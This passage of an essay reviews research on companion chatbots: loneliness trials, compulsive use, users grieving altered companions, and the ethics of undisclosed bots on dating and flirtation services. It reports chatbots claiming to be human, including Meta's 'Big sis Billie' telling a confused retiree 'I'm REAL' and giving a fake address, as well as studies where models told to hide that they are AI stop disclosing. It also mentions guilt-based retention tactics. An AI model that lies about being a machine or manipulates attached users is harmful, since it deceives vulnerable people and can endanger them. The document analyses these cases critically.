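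The warm versions made people more attached. Participants rated their sadness when conversations ended about 6 points higher on a 100-point scale, and their wish for future AI companionship rose by a similar amount. But the gap in how engaging people found the warm and cold versions shrank, from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth.

Kirk and colleagues compare this to the way people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. They found this pattern in 23% of participants and call it a signal of dependency. One additional person showed it for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 when the warm version was combined with personal topics. The signal is much weaker than a diagnosis of addiction, because it depends on whether a person's ratings rose or fell over the month. Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants knew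 they were about to lose the chatbot.

People became most attached to a moderately warm companion, at around λ = 0.5, and the warmest version put them off. A company that wanted attached users would therefore not need an especially gushing companion. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already at about λ = 0.28.

Everyone in this trial talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether a warm chatbot is better than none. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) included a group without a chatbot. In that study, 183 people were assigned either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. But with fewer than 80 people in each group, the study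 was more likely than not to miss an effect smaller than about 0.3 standard deviations.

Replika users who saw the chatbot as more human said it had done more for their relationships with family and friends, but their scores on a separate measure of social health did not support this. Testimonials from enthusiastic users may also describe benefits that such a measure would not support.

### Relief that does not build up

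Shorter experiments have found a clear benefit. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) asked people to rate their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after 15 minutes of one of five activities.

| Activity | People | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with an AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatting with a bot they believed was human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
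| Chatting with another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The AI companion reduced loneliness by about 0.25 standard deviations, as much as a human stranger did. Loneliness also fell among YouTube viewers, but the drop was small enough to be chance. The groups were small partly because about half of the original 601 participants failed a confusing comprehension question, but the results held when the researchers included them.

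In a second experiment, 314 people chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week, while 362 others only reported how lonely they felt. The chatbot users' loneliness fell by about 6 points, or 0.20 SD, during each day's session. But most of that relief had gone by the next day, and their loneliness before each session did not fall any faster over the week than the other group's.

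Companion chatbots seem to relieve loneliness by making users feel heard. In a third experiment, with 1,381 people, a caring companion chatbot reduced loneliness by 8.7 points and an unemotional assistant by 2.1, although both ran on the same language model. A chatbot limited to arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar had no effect on loneliness.

These results fit the longer trials better than they seem to. Someone can feel less lonely after every conversation and be no less lonely at the end of the month. The researchers had also built the companion in these experiments to be caring. It was free and did not interrupt conversations with offers to upgrade.

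*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes an experiment by Li, Folk and colleagues in which texting every day with a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than texting with a supportive chatbot. De Freitas points out that the human pairs had first met briefly in person, which may have helped them. A companion chatbot might still be worth having if the alternative is an evening alone.

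### Taking the chatbot away

Trials that give people a chatbot study new users. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied existing users instead. They paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, half for 14 days and the rest for one day, and used software to block more than thirty services.

The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 SD, and saw more people in person, by 0.18 SD. Two weeks after the break ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 SD, though only 442 people answered that survey. The break had no significant effect on mood or general psychological wellbeing.

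More than four in five participants used ChatGPT mainly for work and other practical tasks, so the trial provides little direct evidence about romance. Some participants said they had asked friends or colleagues for help they would normally have got from AI. People who gave up a companion app might see friends more often, but some might not have any.

A similar trial with companion-app subscribers would be more informative, but the most attached users would be hard to recruit. Zhao and colleagues accepted only people willing to stop for $40 a week, and someone who thinks of the chatbot as a spouse would probably refuse.

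### Why heavy users are lonelier

Surveys often find that heavy chatbot users are lonelier than light users. This doesn't show that chatbots make people lonely, because lonely people have more reason to use them.

Suppose a woman's loneliness is 60 out of 100 when she downloads a companion app. She talks to it for two hours a day, and her loneliness falls to 55. Another woman starts at 30, uses the app for ten minutes a day and ends at 29. A survey taken afterwards would show that the heavy user was almost twice as lonely as the light user, even though the app had helped her more.

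The same problem affects the best-known result of a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 981 people to nine combinations of format (text or voice) and conversation type, and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Those who used it longer ended up lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable. But participants chose how long to use it, and their daily averages ranged from 1 to 28 minutes.

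Fang and colleagues accounted for how lonely each person was at the start, which deals with the problem in the example above. But events during the month could still affect both loneliness and chatbot use. A man whose marriage breaks down in the second week, for example, may become lonelier and talk to the chatbot more, without either causing the other.

Differences between the randomly assigned groups were small. People assigned to discuss personal topics finished 0.03 points lonelier, on a scale from 1 to 4, than those who could discuss anything, but were slightly less dependent on the chatbot. Loneliness fell slightly among participants overall, but the trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the researchers could not rule out other causes, such as holidays or the season.

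Studies that follow the same people for longer are somewhat more informative. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who were still using chatbots intensively had lower wellbeing, and this difference was mostly associated with spending less time with other people in person.

The link from chatbot use to lower wellbeing through less time in company is weak. A 1 SD increase in the intensity of chatbot use was associated with 0.17 SD less time in company, and 1 SD less time in company was associated with about 0.14 SD lower wellbeing. Multiplied together, these give a difference in wellbeing of about 0.02 SD. The researchers measured time in company only in the second survey, so people may have turned to chatbots because they were already seeing less of their friends. Fewer than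 4% of those still using chatbots, about a dozen people, described theirs as a romantic or intimate partner.

### Who is missing from the trials

None of these trials tested the effects of paying for a romantic chatbot for two years. Most participants were new to the chatbot they tested, talked to it for a few minutes a day because researchers paid them to, and stopped within a month. They did not have to decide whether to renew a subscription, and Kirk and colleagues' chatbot did not play the role of a girlfriend.

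Averages can also hide opposite effects on different users. If a companion helped half its users by 0.2 SD and harmed the other half as much, the average effect in a trial would be zero. Rare harms and benefits are even harder to detect. A trial of 2,000 people would most likely include no case of a harm that affects one user in 10,000, so it could not confirm or rule out the kind of harm alleged in lawsuits over users' deaths. In a survey that De Freitas cites, 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent their suicide, but nobody can check what would have happened without it.

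### Attachment

De Freitas argues that long relationships with AI companions are attachments in the psychological sense, a bond first described between infants and their carers. Psychologists recognise an attachment by four signs: people try to stay close to the other party, suffer when separated, turn to them for comfort, and gain enough security from them to get on with the rest of life.

The evidence is better for some of these signs than for others. In one interview study, 14 Replika users described talking to it daily, often at fixed times such as bedtime. In a survey, users said they felt closer to their Replika than to anyone except a close family member. The experiments on loneliness support the claim that companions give comfort. De Freitas concedes that the evidence for the fourth sign is the most tentative. Some users say that a companion helps them relate to other people, but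 few studies have compared companions with other kinds of support.

De Freitas also calls companions "hyper attachment objects" because they are always available, appear empathetic and never seem to judge. The term fits better when companions are compared with other technologies than with living beings. Replika users told researchers they would mourn their companion more than apps, cars or game characters, but less than a pet.

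De Freitas argues that a companion that seems hurt or needy may lead users to look after it, so that leaving means losing a source of comfort and also abandoning someone who appears to need them. He predicts that guilt-inducing goodbyes will work better on more attached users. In the farewell experiments, guilt did not explain why people stayed, but the participants had known the chatbot for only a few minutes. The prediction still needs to be tested on users who are already attached to a companion.

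### Compulsive use

Some users say they can't stop using chatbots. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments by people who described their own chatbot use as addictive. The "genie" in the title refers to a chatbot's ability to give users exactly what they ask for with almost no effort.

The researchers sorted the accounts by what kept people returning to the chatbots. In escapist roleplay (125 accounts), users became absorbed in invented worlds and characters. In the pseudosocial companion type (86), they grew attached to a chatbot as a friend, relative or partner. In the epistemic rabbit hole type (13), they pursued information. The type was unclear in the remaining accounts.

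The table shows how often the main symptoms appeared in accounts of the two larger types, counting only accounts that mentioned at least one symptom.

| Symptom | Escapist roleplay | Pseudosocial companion |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot dominates thoughts and behaviour | 66% | 47% |
| Use interferes with work, study or daily life | 34% | 33% |
| Failed attempts to cut down | 23% | 22% |
| Distress when unable to use it | 17% | 22% |
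| Difficulty managing emotions | 17% | 36% |

Romance appears in both types. One person who fell in love with a character called "Clingy GF" is classed as having a pseudosocial companion, and another who kept writing love stories with a television character is classed as an escapist. The distinction could matter for treatment, since Shen and colleagues suggest that replacing the chatbot with another activity may work better for escapists. Someone who misses a partner is less likely to be satisfied with a new hobby.

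The study can't show how common any of this is. The researchers found the posts by searching for words such as "addiction", "hooked" and "obsession", so it is unsurprising that the symptoms match those of addiction. Some psychologists doubt that chatbot addiction exists as a separate condition, because there is little evidence that it seriously impairs people's lives. The posts are some evidence against this view, as several people described neglecting schoolwork or reinstalling an app each time they deleted it. In 2025, Character.AI's account deletion page discouraged users from leaving by warning that they would lose "the love that we shared".

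Loneliness and dependence can reinforce each other. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of how people come to depend on AI companions, felt sad about confiding in an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". Others began to rely on a chatbot for advice after it repeatedly comforted them.

### When the company changes the partner

A company can alter or remove a companion overnight. In February 2023 Replika removed erotic role-play, a feature that subscribers had paid for, after Italy's data protection authority took action against the company. Users still had their companions, but many felt that a different person was answering.

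*Mourning the Loss of AI Companions* (2026), a paper by De Freitas and three colleagues, compares Reddit posts from before and after that change with posts about OpenAI replacing an older ChatGPT model with GPT-5. According to De Freitas's summary, both changes angered users, but Replika's produced more sadness and more talk of having lost the companion completely. Users of either service who described the chatbot as an attachment figure were more likely to express poor mental health.

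Upset people have more reason to post, so these comparisons may exaggerate how badly the average user took the news. Still, given the timing, the updates probably caused the distress. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) cites similar findings from other disruptions, after which users immediately expressed more anxiety, grief and suicidal feeling. Reactions tended to be worse where users had little help with the transition.

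In the most recent large withdrawal, several companies restricted or retired user-created companions in China around the time new national rules took effect on July 15, 2026. *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 89 posts on the social network RedNote, with more than 3,400 comments and replies. Companies differed in how much warning they gave and whether they let users save their conversations.

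Users copied chat histories, character descriptions and pictures to another service when they could. Some asked the companion to summarise its personality and their shared memories before it disappeared. The results often disappointed them. One user said the companion felt like someone else after the move. Another, who had known a companion for nearly three years, doubted that a copy with the same memories could be the same companion.

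A user can copy a companion's persona prompt and stored notes, but not the language model that turned them into replies. A different model will word its replies differently, even when given the same notes about, for example, a sister's operation. Some people therefore kept their old accounts in case the original came back. Yuan and colleagues aimed to understand these reactions rather than count them, so their study can't show how many users grieved or for how long. Many more people could face the same loss if Character.AI finds no buyer and closes.

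### What users spend

The trials provide no evidence about users' spending, because participants were paid rather than charged. Income rankings give only a total for each app, not what a typical customer spends or how unequal spending is among customers.

The extreme cases of spending come from sites that charge for each message. Maria, an AmoLatina customer interviewed by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, spent $61,141 on three men in about two years. A flat subscription of $20 a month would take more than 250 years to cost as much. Companion apps that also sell gifts, pictures or games of chance have no such limit on spending.

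Whether a few users supply most of the revenue depends partly on how unevenly people use a service, and Chai's figures suggest that use is very uneven. On the day in 2022 that its researchers counted, the 1.2% of conversations with more than 500 messages must have contained at least 5.4 million messages in total. The shorter half of conversations, with ten messages or fewer each, contained at most 2.7 million.

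If a company charged a fixed price for every message, the longest 1.2% of conversations would bring in at least twice as much as the shortest half. Chai did not charge this way, and heavy users might not pay for everything they now get free. At Ashley Madison, about 70% of revenue came from repeat purchases, but this figure does not show how many customers made them. A company's billing records could show how much of its revenue comes from heavy users.

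### Finding out that the admirer was a bot

Replika's users knew they were talking to software, unlike people who discover that an admirer they thought was human is software. Experiments have measured the effect of this false belief while people still hold it. In the 15-minute study by De Freitas and colleagues, loneliness fell by about 10 points among people who believed the chatbot was human, compared with 7 among those who knew it was AI.

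Only 37% of the participants who were told they were talking to a person believed it, and the researchers left out the rest, which weakens that comparison. The believers had also started out lonelier, so they had more room to improve. The researchers collected all the ratings before revealing the deception, so they did not measure how people felt once they knew.

In the dating-site and OnlyFans cases, the only evidence of how users are affected after discovering the deception is testimony, mostly about hired writers. Customers have told journalists and courts that they felt cheated, and some want their money back. These accounts show that the experience can be painful and expensive. However, they come from people who found out and chose to complain, so they cannot be used to determine how most people react or how long the distress lasts.

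Users may discover the deception gradually. Even after tracing her admirer's photographs to a model, Maria still believes that he wrote some of the messages. Someone in her position may lose the relationship, the money and confidence in their own judgement, so they have a reason to hold on to any explanation that preserves some of these.

Experiments that deceive participants normally end by telling them the truth. Without prolonging the deception, researchers could give participants a short survey a week later and compare their answers with those of a group that had known from the start. This would show whether learning the truth had made people lonelier or less willing to trust the next stranger who wrote to them.

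## Is it wrong to hide that the admirer is a machine?

A customer who never learns that his admirer was software may never feel hurt. If the seller has still wronged him, it must be because of how it got his money and his confidences. Philosophers have mostly studied this kind of problem through examples about sex and property, but much of what they say also applies to paid flirtation.

### Lying, deceiving and withholding

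According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted definition of lying is making a statement you believe to be false to another person with the intention that they believe it. Under this definition, the statement is a lie even if the other person doesn't believe it.

On the traditional definition, to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Someone has to end up with a false belief, but the deceiver doesn't have to say anything false. An unmarried man can deceive people by wearing a wedding ring. Some philosophers add that a person also deceives by sustaining a false belief that someone else would otherwise have lost.

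A dating site can deceive a man before anyone writes to him, by showing him an invented woman who seems to live nearby. It can also deceive him with true statements, which philosophers call paltering. For example, when a man asks whether the woman is real, Texting Factory permits the reply that she is only there to chat. The reply is true but incomplete, and he continues to believe she is real.

Withholding information is harder to classify. The philosopher Tom Dougherty, in *Deception and Consent*, notes that he conceals his address from his readers without deceiving them. *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* counts deliberate withholding as deception when it leads the other person to a false conclusion. Dougherty's definition of deception excludes merely allowing someone's existing false belief to continue.

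This disagreement hardly matters for a fake dating profile, because the site created the false belief. It matters more on a companion app, where a user might gradually become convinced, without encouragement, that a person is writing the messages. A company that noticed this and kept quiet would not be deceiving the user by Dougherty's definition, though it might be by Ellin's.

People can lie through machines, for example by entering false answers at a bank's cash machine. The studio that instructed Claude never to disclose that it was automated deceived its users, because it wanted them to hold a false belief and used software to produce it. It is doubtful whether a chatbot can itself lie, since a language model may not believe anything, but the studio's deception doesn't depend on that.

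### The argument from consent

The main argument against undisclosed bots has four premises:

1. The customer agrees to pay for contact with a person.
2. The seller causes him to believe that he is getting it, or keeps that belief alive.
3. The belief decides the purchase, because he is unwilling to pay for the same messages from software.
4. Agreement that someone obtains by deceiving a person about a deciding fact is not valid consent.

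The seller therefore takes his money without valid consent. The same reasoning applies to the secrets and photographs he shares, if he would not have shared them with a company's software.

Dougherty (2013), in *Sex, Lies, and Consent*, gives the best-known defence of the fourth premise. He defines valid consent as the consent you need from someone to avoid violating their rights. He calls a deciding fact a deal-breaker, meaning a feature that makes someone unwilling to go ahead, all things considered, rather than one they merely dislike.

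Dougherty writes mainly about people who lie to get someone into bed, but in one argument he imagines that Aisha asks to leave her dog in his flat. She knows he loathes Chihuahuas, so she says it is a Great Dane, and he hands over the key. He comes home to a Chihuahua. Dougherty concludes that Aisha has in effect trespassed, because he agreed to let in a dog but not that one.

The case is clearest if he told Aisha beforehand that he would not have a Chihuahua in the flat. Dougherty argues that it is enough for her to know he would object, or even to be unsure and lie in case he does. Dating sites are usually unsure which men would refuse to pay for software, so they hide its use from all of them.

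Many customers have probably never considered whether they would pay to flirt with a machine. Dougherty's account covers them too. He argues that people give up only the rights they intend to give up, and that intentions have unspoken limits. Someone who sets out to buy a puppy doesn't intend to buy one with rabies, even if they never think about rabies. Similarly, a man who buys credits to write to women can intend to pay only for messages from women, even if he has never thought about bots.

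Dougherty concludes that deceiving someone into sex is seriously wrong, but it is so serious because control over sexual contact with one's own body is especially important. Rights over money matter less, so his argument supports the claim that an undisclosed bot takes money without consent, but not that a $40 loss is as serious as sexual assault. Deception involving sexual messages and naked photographs is probably between the two in seriousness, since no one touches the customer but he loses control over who shares in his sexual life.

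### Objections to Dougherty's principle

Dougherty's principle is controversial even among people who dislike deception. Jubb (2017), in *Consent and Deception*, imagines a landlord who accepts only tenants who promise to sing in the shower. A tenant who lies about this deceives the landlord about a deal-breaker, but Jubb sees nothing wrong with the lie. He thinks privacy and other good reasons for concealment can make a lie acceptable.

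Bromwich and Millum (2018), in *Lies, Control, and Consent*, agree with Dougherty that such deception invalidates consent but disagree about why. They argue that it does so because it lets the deceiver control the other person's decision. They challenge Dougherty's explanation with one of his own cases, in which Courtney lets Candace store antique skis in her basement. Neither knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin, and Courtney would have refused if she had known. Dougherty accepts that Courtney did not validly consent, though he thinks Candace is blameless. Bromwich and Millum reply that if any unknown deal-breaker invalidates consent, two people who have just met would need to spend at least an hour going through possible deal-breakers before sex.

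Tilton and Jenkins Ichikawa (2021) offer another explanation in *Not What I Agreed To*. They argue that some deceived people do give valid consent, but to something other than what happened.

None of these alternatives helps the seller of an undisclosed bot much. The seller controls the customer's decision by choosing what the customer believes, and the customer does not get what he agreed to buy. Jubb thinks it is wrong for a landlord to lie about owning the property, and a dating site that has no woman to introduce is more like that landlord than like the tenant who won't sing. The site also has no obvious privacy interest that would justify the lie.

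The argument also works without Dougherty's strong principle. In *Deception and Consent*, Dougherty notes that people tolerate some exaggeration in commerce, but that sellers may not deceive buyers about critical features of a product. Calling Elena the most charming nurse in Leeds would be exaggeration, but her existence is a critical feature on any service that advertises real people.

### Two customers with the same transcript

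Suppose Martin and Paul each sent Elena, the imaginary nurse, 600 messages at 10 cents a message, and their conversations were word for word the same. Before paying, Martin read a clear notice that Elena was a character and that software wrote her lines, while Paul saw only a dating profile. Both enjoyed writing to her for a month, then stopped and never learned anything more about her.

Unlike Martin, Paul did not get what he paid for, although his month was just as pleasant and nothing in the transcript shows the difference. The company wronged him in how it sold him the conversation.

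Both men told Elena that their marriages were failing. Martin knowingly typed this into a company's software, while Paul thought he was confiding in a woman who had confided in him. Paul may also have turned down a colleague's dinner invitation because of her. Martin might have done the same, but he would have known he was choosing a chatbot over dinner with a colleague.

At one point each man asked, "Are you real?" and Elena replied, "Of course I am, silly." Martin was playing along with the story and the reply was part of it, but Paul had begun to wonder, and the reply kept him believing that she was a real person.

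### What the seller could say in its defence

Paul's enjoyment means that the seller did less damage, but it doesn't mean that Paul consented. Dougherty answers defences like "he enjoyed himself" by comparing the deception to trespass. A stranger who walks through someone's garden without permission does wrong even if they don't damage the flower beds, and does worse if they trample them. Some of Paul's enjoyment may also have depended on the deception, as the experiment by Kleinert and colleagues suggests.

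A fraud does not become acceptable because it is common or because the victim should have guessed. Perhaps Paul should have guessed, since flirting software is now widely known and Ashley Madison's president called bots widespread in the industry as early as 2016. Dougherty imagines a man, Carlo, who runs a Ponzi scheme. Some of Carlo's victims took every precaution and others believed him partly because they wanted to, but he acts just as badly towards both.

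However, some customers aren't fooled. Dougherty mentions a bar so notorious for lies that its regulars believe nothing they hear there. A man who assumes that Elena is probably a bot and writes to her for fun is in a similar position, and the seller has not deceived him. As people learn more about these services, fewer customers will be deceived, but that doesn't excuse deceiving the rest.

A better defence is that the customer accepted terms stating that some profiles were fictional. If he read and believed them, he is in Martin's position and has no complaint. If he accepted them without reading, he still has the false belief, and every message from Elena helps to sustain it. Bromwich and Millum distinguish what the person seeking consent must disclose from what the person giving it must understand. The clause may count as a form of disclosure, but a customer who hasn't read it still doesn't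 understand what he is paying for, and the seller's own profiles contradict it.

A man who has no idea that Elena may be invented hasn't accepted that risk by clicking, though the seller might argue that he has. People do validly accept such risks, for example when they bid at auction for a locked storage unit without seeing inside, but those bidders know that the unit may be full of rubbish.

Texting Factory's ban on operators revealing that they are paid to chat weakens this defence further, because it suggests the company worries that users would want their money back if they knew. The company could argue that the ban protects the fantasy, as a theatre expects its actors to stay in character, but a theatre audience already knows it is watching actors.

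Finally, the seller might say that the customer would have paid anyway. If so, the third premise is false for that customer. Dougherty accepts that consent is still valid despite deception if the person would have gone ahead knowing the truth. Millions of people use companion apps that are openly labelled as AI, so there must be some customers like this. But the seller has to claim that the customer would have paid the same price. A man might pay 2 cents for a message from software but not $1.

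Asking what a user would have done had he known the admirer was a machine is only a rough test of what he was willing to buy, as Dougherty warns in his later paper. Suppose a man wants only to meet a woman, but an honest notice would have made him curious enough about the technology to buy credits and try it. The notice would have given him a different reason to buy, so this doesn't show that he was willing to buy software when he thought he was writing to a woman.

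The seller also can't tell which customers would have bought credits if they had known the admirer was a machine. If 300 out of 1,000 would have, the seller has taken money from the other 700 without valid consent, and it was reckless towards all 1,000. A company that believes its customers don't care could test this by clearly labelling half its profiles as machines and comparing sales.

### Would a hired writer make it right?

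If a person wrote Elena's messages, the customer would at least be in contact with a human being. But most people on a dating site want more than that, and they think they are writing to a particular woman who likes them and might meet them.

Dougherty discusses a case by the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd in which Alice sleeps with an impostor, Brian, because she thinks he is Robert Redford. Alice intends to sleep with the man in front of her, but she also intends to sleep with Redford, and if that matters to her decision, she hasn't validly consented. A dating customer likewise intends to write both to whoever is answering and to Elena from Leeds. A hired writer satisfies only the first intention.

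Replacing the bot with a hired writer would therefore correct only one of the customer's false beliefs. A lonely customer who mainly wanted a person to read his messages would get that, and the reader might notice if he was in trouble. Another customer might find the arrangement worse, because he may have told Elena things he would rather have a computer process than a team of strangers read in shifts.

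On OnlyFans, the creator is at least a real person. A subscriber who only wants pictures and sexual talk may not care who writes the messages, but one who has paid for her personal attention has a stronger complaint. Jubb argues that impersonating someone with whom another person is intimate is wrong, apart from any question of consent to sex, because it can damage their relationship. He thinks it is worse if the impostor uses the pretence to learn secrets. The subscriber can still object to the impersonation even if the creator has agreed to it.

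### Companion apps that claim to be human

A companion app that says its characters are AI is easier to defend, because its customers, like Martin, know what they are buying. But the characters may then deny being software. On November 2 and 7, 2026, Phillips asked seven characters on five services whether they were, and five of the characters claimed in some way to be human.

Two of the five played time travellers. One, on Character.AI, answered, "Yes, I am. Why do you ask?" The other, on Kindroid, replied, "I am, mostly", and explained that it had been born human but had lived unnaturally long. Few people would mistake either for a real person. Pi answered plainly that it was an AI but said it was still "fully present", which shows that a chatbot can be honest and warm at the same time.

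The most troubling exchange was on Nomi, where the character said it definitely thought it was human. Phillips then asked whether anyone on the platform was AI. That question was hard to take as part of a story because it was about the service. The character replied that it was "a Nomi" but couldn't say whether it was truly an AI.

Phillips knew the answers and was not deceived. But a confused user would type the same words, and the software would have only those words and the earlier conversation to go on.

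### Big sis Billie

Thongbue "Bue" Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey, asked the question in earnest. He had had a stroke in 2017 and had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. In March 2025 he began messaging "Big sis Billie" on Facebook, an AI character that Meta had adapted from an earlier one it made with the model Kendall Jenner. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) is based on the full transcript, about a thousand words long, which his family gave to Reuters.

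Bue's first message was the single letter "T", apparently a typing error, and the chatbot began to flirt. He told it that he had had a stroke and was confused, and that he liked it. The chatbot said it had feelings for him "beyond just sisterly love". When Bue suggested meeting before they went any further, it offered to visit him that weekend.

Bue then asked repeatedly whether Billie was real. "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" the chatbot answered. When he asked where she lived, it gave him a made-up New York address with a door code.

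On March 25 he packed a suitcase. His wife and daughter tried to talk him out of going, and his son called the police, who said they could not stop him. He fell near a car park while hurrying to the station in the dark, injuring his head and neck, and died three days later. Meta declined to comment on his death or to explain why it let chatbots claim to be real people.

Meta had disclosed that Billie was software. The conversation opened with a notice that AI generated the messages, and the letters "AI" appeared in small type under the character's name. But Billie's first few messages pushed the notice off the screen. A blue tick, which Meta uses to show that a profile is authentic, appeared beside the name.

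Bue's daughter Julie did not object to the chatbot telling him what he wanted to hear. "But why did it have to lie?" she asked. She thinks an honest answer would probably have put him off the trip. No one can be sure, since he later ignored his family's pleas to stay at home, but the transcript supports her view. Bue hesitated, asked the question on which the trip depended, and asked for the address only after the chatbot reassured him.

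He did not pay for these conversations, so the consent argument applies without its premise about buying contact with a person. He agreed to visit a woman because he falsely believed she existed.

### Where role-play ends

Companies can defend such answers as role-play. An actor who says "I am dying" on stage is not lying, because he doesn't intend the audience to believe it. The same reasoning covers most of what a companion character says about its job, childhood or day, provided that the user understands it is role-play. Martin, for example, doesn't object to Elena's fictional manager.

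But if an actor says he is dying so that the audience will think he really is, he is lying on the traditional definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. The defence depends on both sides knowing that the words are part of a fiction. According to Horwitz, Bue never expressed any wish for romantic role-play, and he wasn't asking his question as part of a story.

*Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes questions about identity, such as "Are you a human?", from questions about a role, such as "Are you my girlfriend?" or "Are you a woman?" Software can play a girlfriend and truthfully say that it is one within the relationship, but it can't be both an AI and a human being. The paper therefore argues that a chatbot should always answer the identity question honestly. The chatbot can otherwise stay in character, so users who enjoy the fiction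 aren't constantly reminded that it is a machine.

This rule will sometimes interrupt a game. A user playing an elf may ask a stranger in the forest whether he is human and not want an explanation of language models. But the interruption does much less harm than a false answer, because the player loses a moment of atmosphere and can carry on, whereas someone like Bue may act on what he is told. A character could even ask, "Do you want an answer from outside the story?" A confused user would learn from the question alone that there was a story.

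Software can also check for signs that a question is sincere, such as that the user never set up a fiction, has asked several times, or is about to travel or send money. Bue's conversation had all three. A question about the service itself, like the one Phillips asked on Nomi, is another strong sign.

People often don't ask directly, though. For *RealityTest* (2026), some of the same researchers gave 784 people in 49 countries imaginary conversations and asked what they would say next to find out whether they were talking to an AI. Only 31% of the 3,152 responses asked outright. Another 18% asked about the other party's life, such as whether they were married, and 11% asked for something software might not be able to do, such as a video call. People were less likely to ask directly in dating scenarios, probably because the question could offend a real match.

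Even a model that answered 92% of direct questions honestly, the best rate in the study, would therefore give an honest answer to a direct question in only about 28% of these attempts (0.31 × 0.92). Some indirect questions would also reveal that it is a machine, and people can ask again. But answering honestly when asked is only a minimum. It does little for a dating customer who is too polite to ask, and Gausen and colleagues acknowledge that it can't directly help people who never suspect they are talking to a machine.

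### Who is responsible

Several parties usually contribute to a chatbot's false answer. One company trains the language model, another builds the app and writes the persona, and hired workers may send some of the messages. Dougherty quotes the philosopher David Archard's warning against a "zero-sum picture of responsibility", in which a victim's carelessness makes the criminal less guilty. The same warning makes sense for people who do wrong together, since one person's guilt doesn't reduce the others'.

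The seller normally bears the most blame, because it decides what customers learn before they pay and it takes their money. A persona alone can lead a chatbot to claim to be human, even if the seller never told it to. In tests by Gausen and colleagues, most text models said they were AI almost every time when set up as ordinary assistants, but telling them to play a 20-year-old called Jane could cut the rate to under half. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) found a similar fall, from over 99% to 36%, when models played professionals such as a neurosurgeon or financial adviser. A company that writes a human persona can therefore foresee false answers, and it can find out how common they are by asking the chatbot a few hundred times whether it is an AI.

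Character.AI can't check every character its users write in advance, but it can apply one rule about identity questions to all of them.

A model supplier often can't see the advertising or the price, and in the studio's case resellers also hid who the customer was. But the supplier influences what its model says when someone asks whether it is a machine. *RealityTest* varied the instructions given to the three text models and three speech models that had most often disclosed that they were machines.

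| Instructions to the model | Replies that disclosed it was AI |
|---|---|
| None | 75–91% |
| Play a role | 52–78% |
| Never say you are AI | 3–27% |

One sentence from the app maker could usually stop even the most honest models from admitting they were AI. These tests predate today's leading models, which may do better. When Gausen and colleagues added an instruction to always disclose, models that were also told to hide the truth still disclosed less than 25% of the time. They recommend training models to be honest about being AI whatever the app maker instructs, while leaving style and personality adjustable. A model supplier that knows about this weakness and leaves it in place shares some responsibility for the resulting lies, though less than the app maker who asked for them.

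Meta alone was responsible for Big sis Billie, because it supplied the model, ran the service and created the character, whereas users create most characters on its platforms. The chatbot told Bue "I'm REAL", but no employee typed those words, so it may be wrong to say that anyone at Meta lied to him. However, on the standard view, which Dougherty adopts, people are also culpable when they recklessly take an excessive risk of doing wrong. Meta's internal standards for its chatbots, which were more than 200 pages long, allowed romantic role-play. Horwitz found nothing in them to stop a chatbot from claiming to be a real person or proposing a meeting. Four months after Bue's death, Meta's characters were still doing both.

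Hired workers have the least power and often the closest view of the person they are deceiving. A chat operator who invents a dentist's appointment to put off an 83-year-old man knows that the man is hoping to meet someone who doesn't exist. Low pay and a lack of other work make this easier to excuse, but the operator is still deceiving him. The gig workers on the studio's apps may have known much less. Someone who took video calls under their own name could have believed that the other profiles also belonged to real people, without knowing that their own face helped sell conversations with software.

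## Is simulated love wrong when the user knows?

Martin read the notice that Elena is software before he paid, so he can't complain that the company promised him a woman. Suppose he now pays $15 a month to chat with Elena, and one evening she writes that she loves him. Critics make three accusations against companies in cases like this: the chatbot misrepresents feelings, the service manipulates its users, and it exploits their loneliness. Each accusation depends on different facts, so a company may be guilty of one but not another.

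### Feelings on the screen

The first charge holds only if Elena's message conveys something false about what she feels and misleads Martin by doing so.

John Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, divides deception by robots into three kinds. In external state deception, a robot misrepresents the outside world, as when a medical robot exaggerates an illness to sell treatment. In superficial state deception, it seems to have an ability or inner state that it lacks. In hidden state deception, it conceals one that it has, as when a robot turns its eyes away from someone while a concealed camera keeps recording. Danaher writes about machines with bodies, but the distinctions apply to chatbots too.

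If Elena feels nothing, "I love you" looks like superficial state deception. Danaher argues that such signals usually aren't deceptive. He bases this on what he calls ethical behaviourism, the view that behaviour is the best evidence anyone has of another's feelings. Danaher's partner can't look inside his head to check that he loves her, so she has to judge by how he acts. If a robot's loving behaviour is consistent and complete enough, people are justified in treating the love as genuine. Danaher doesn't claim that love is only behaviour.

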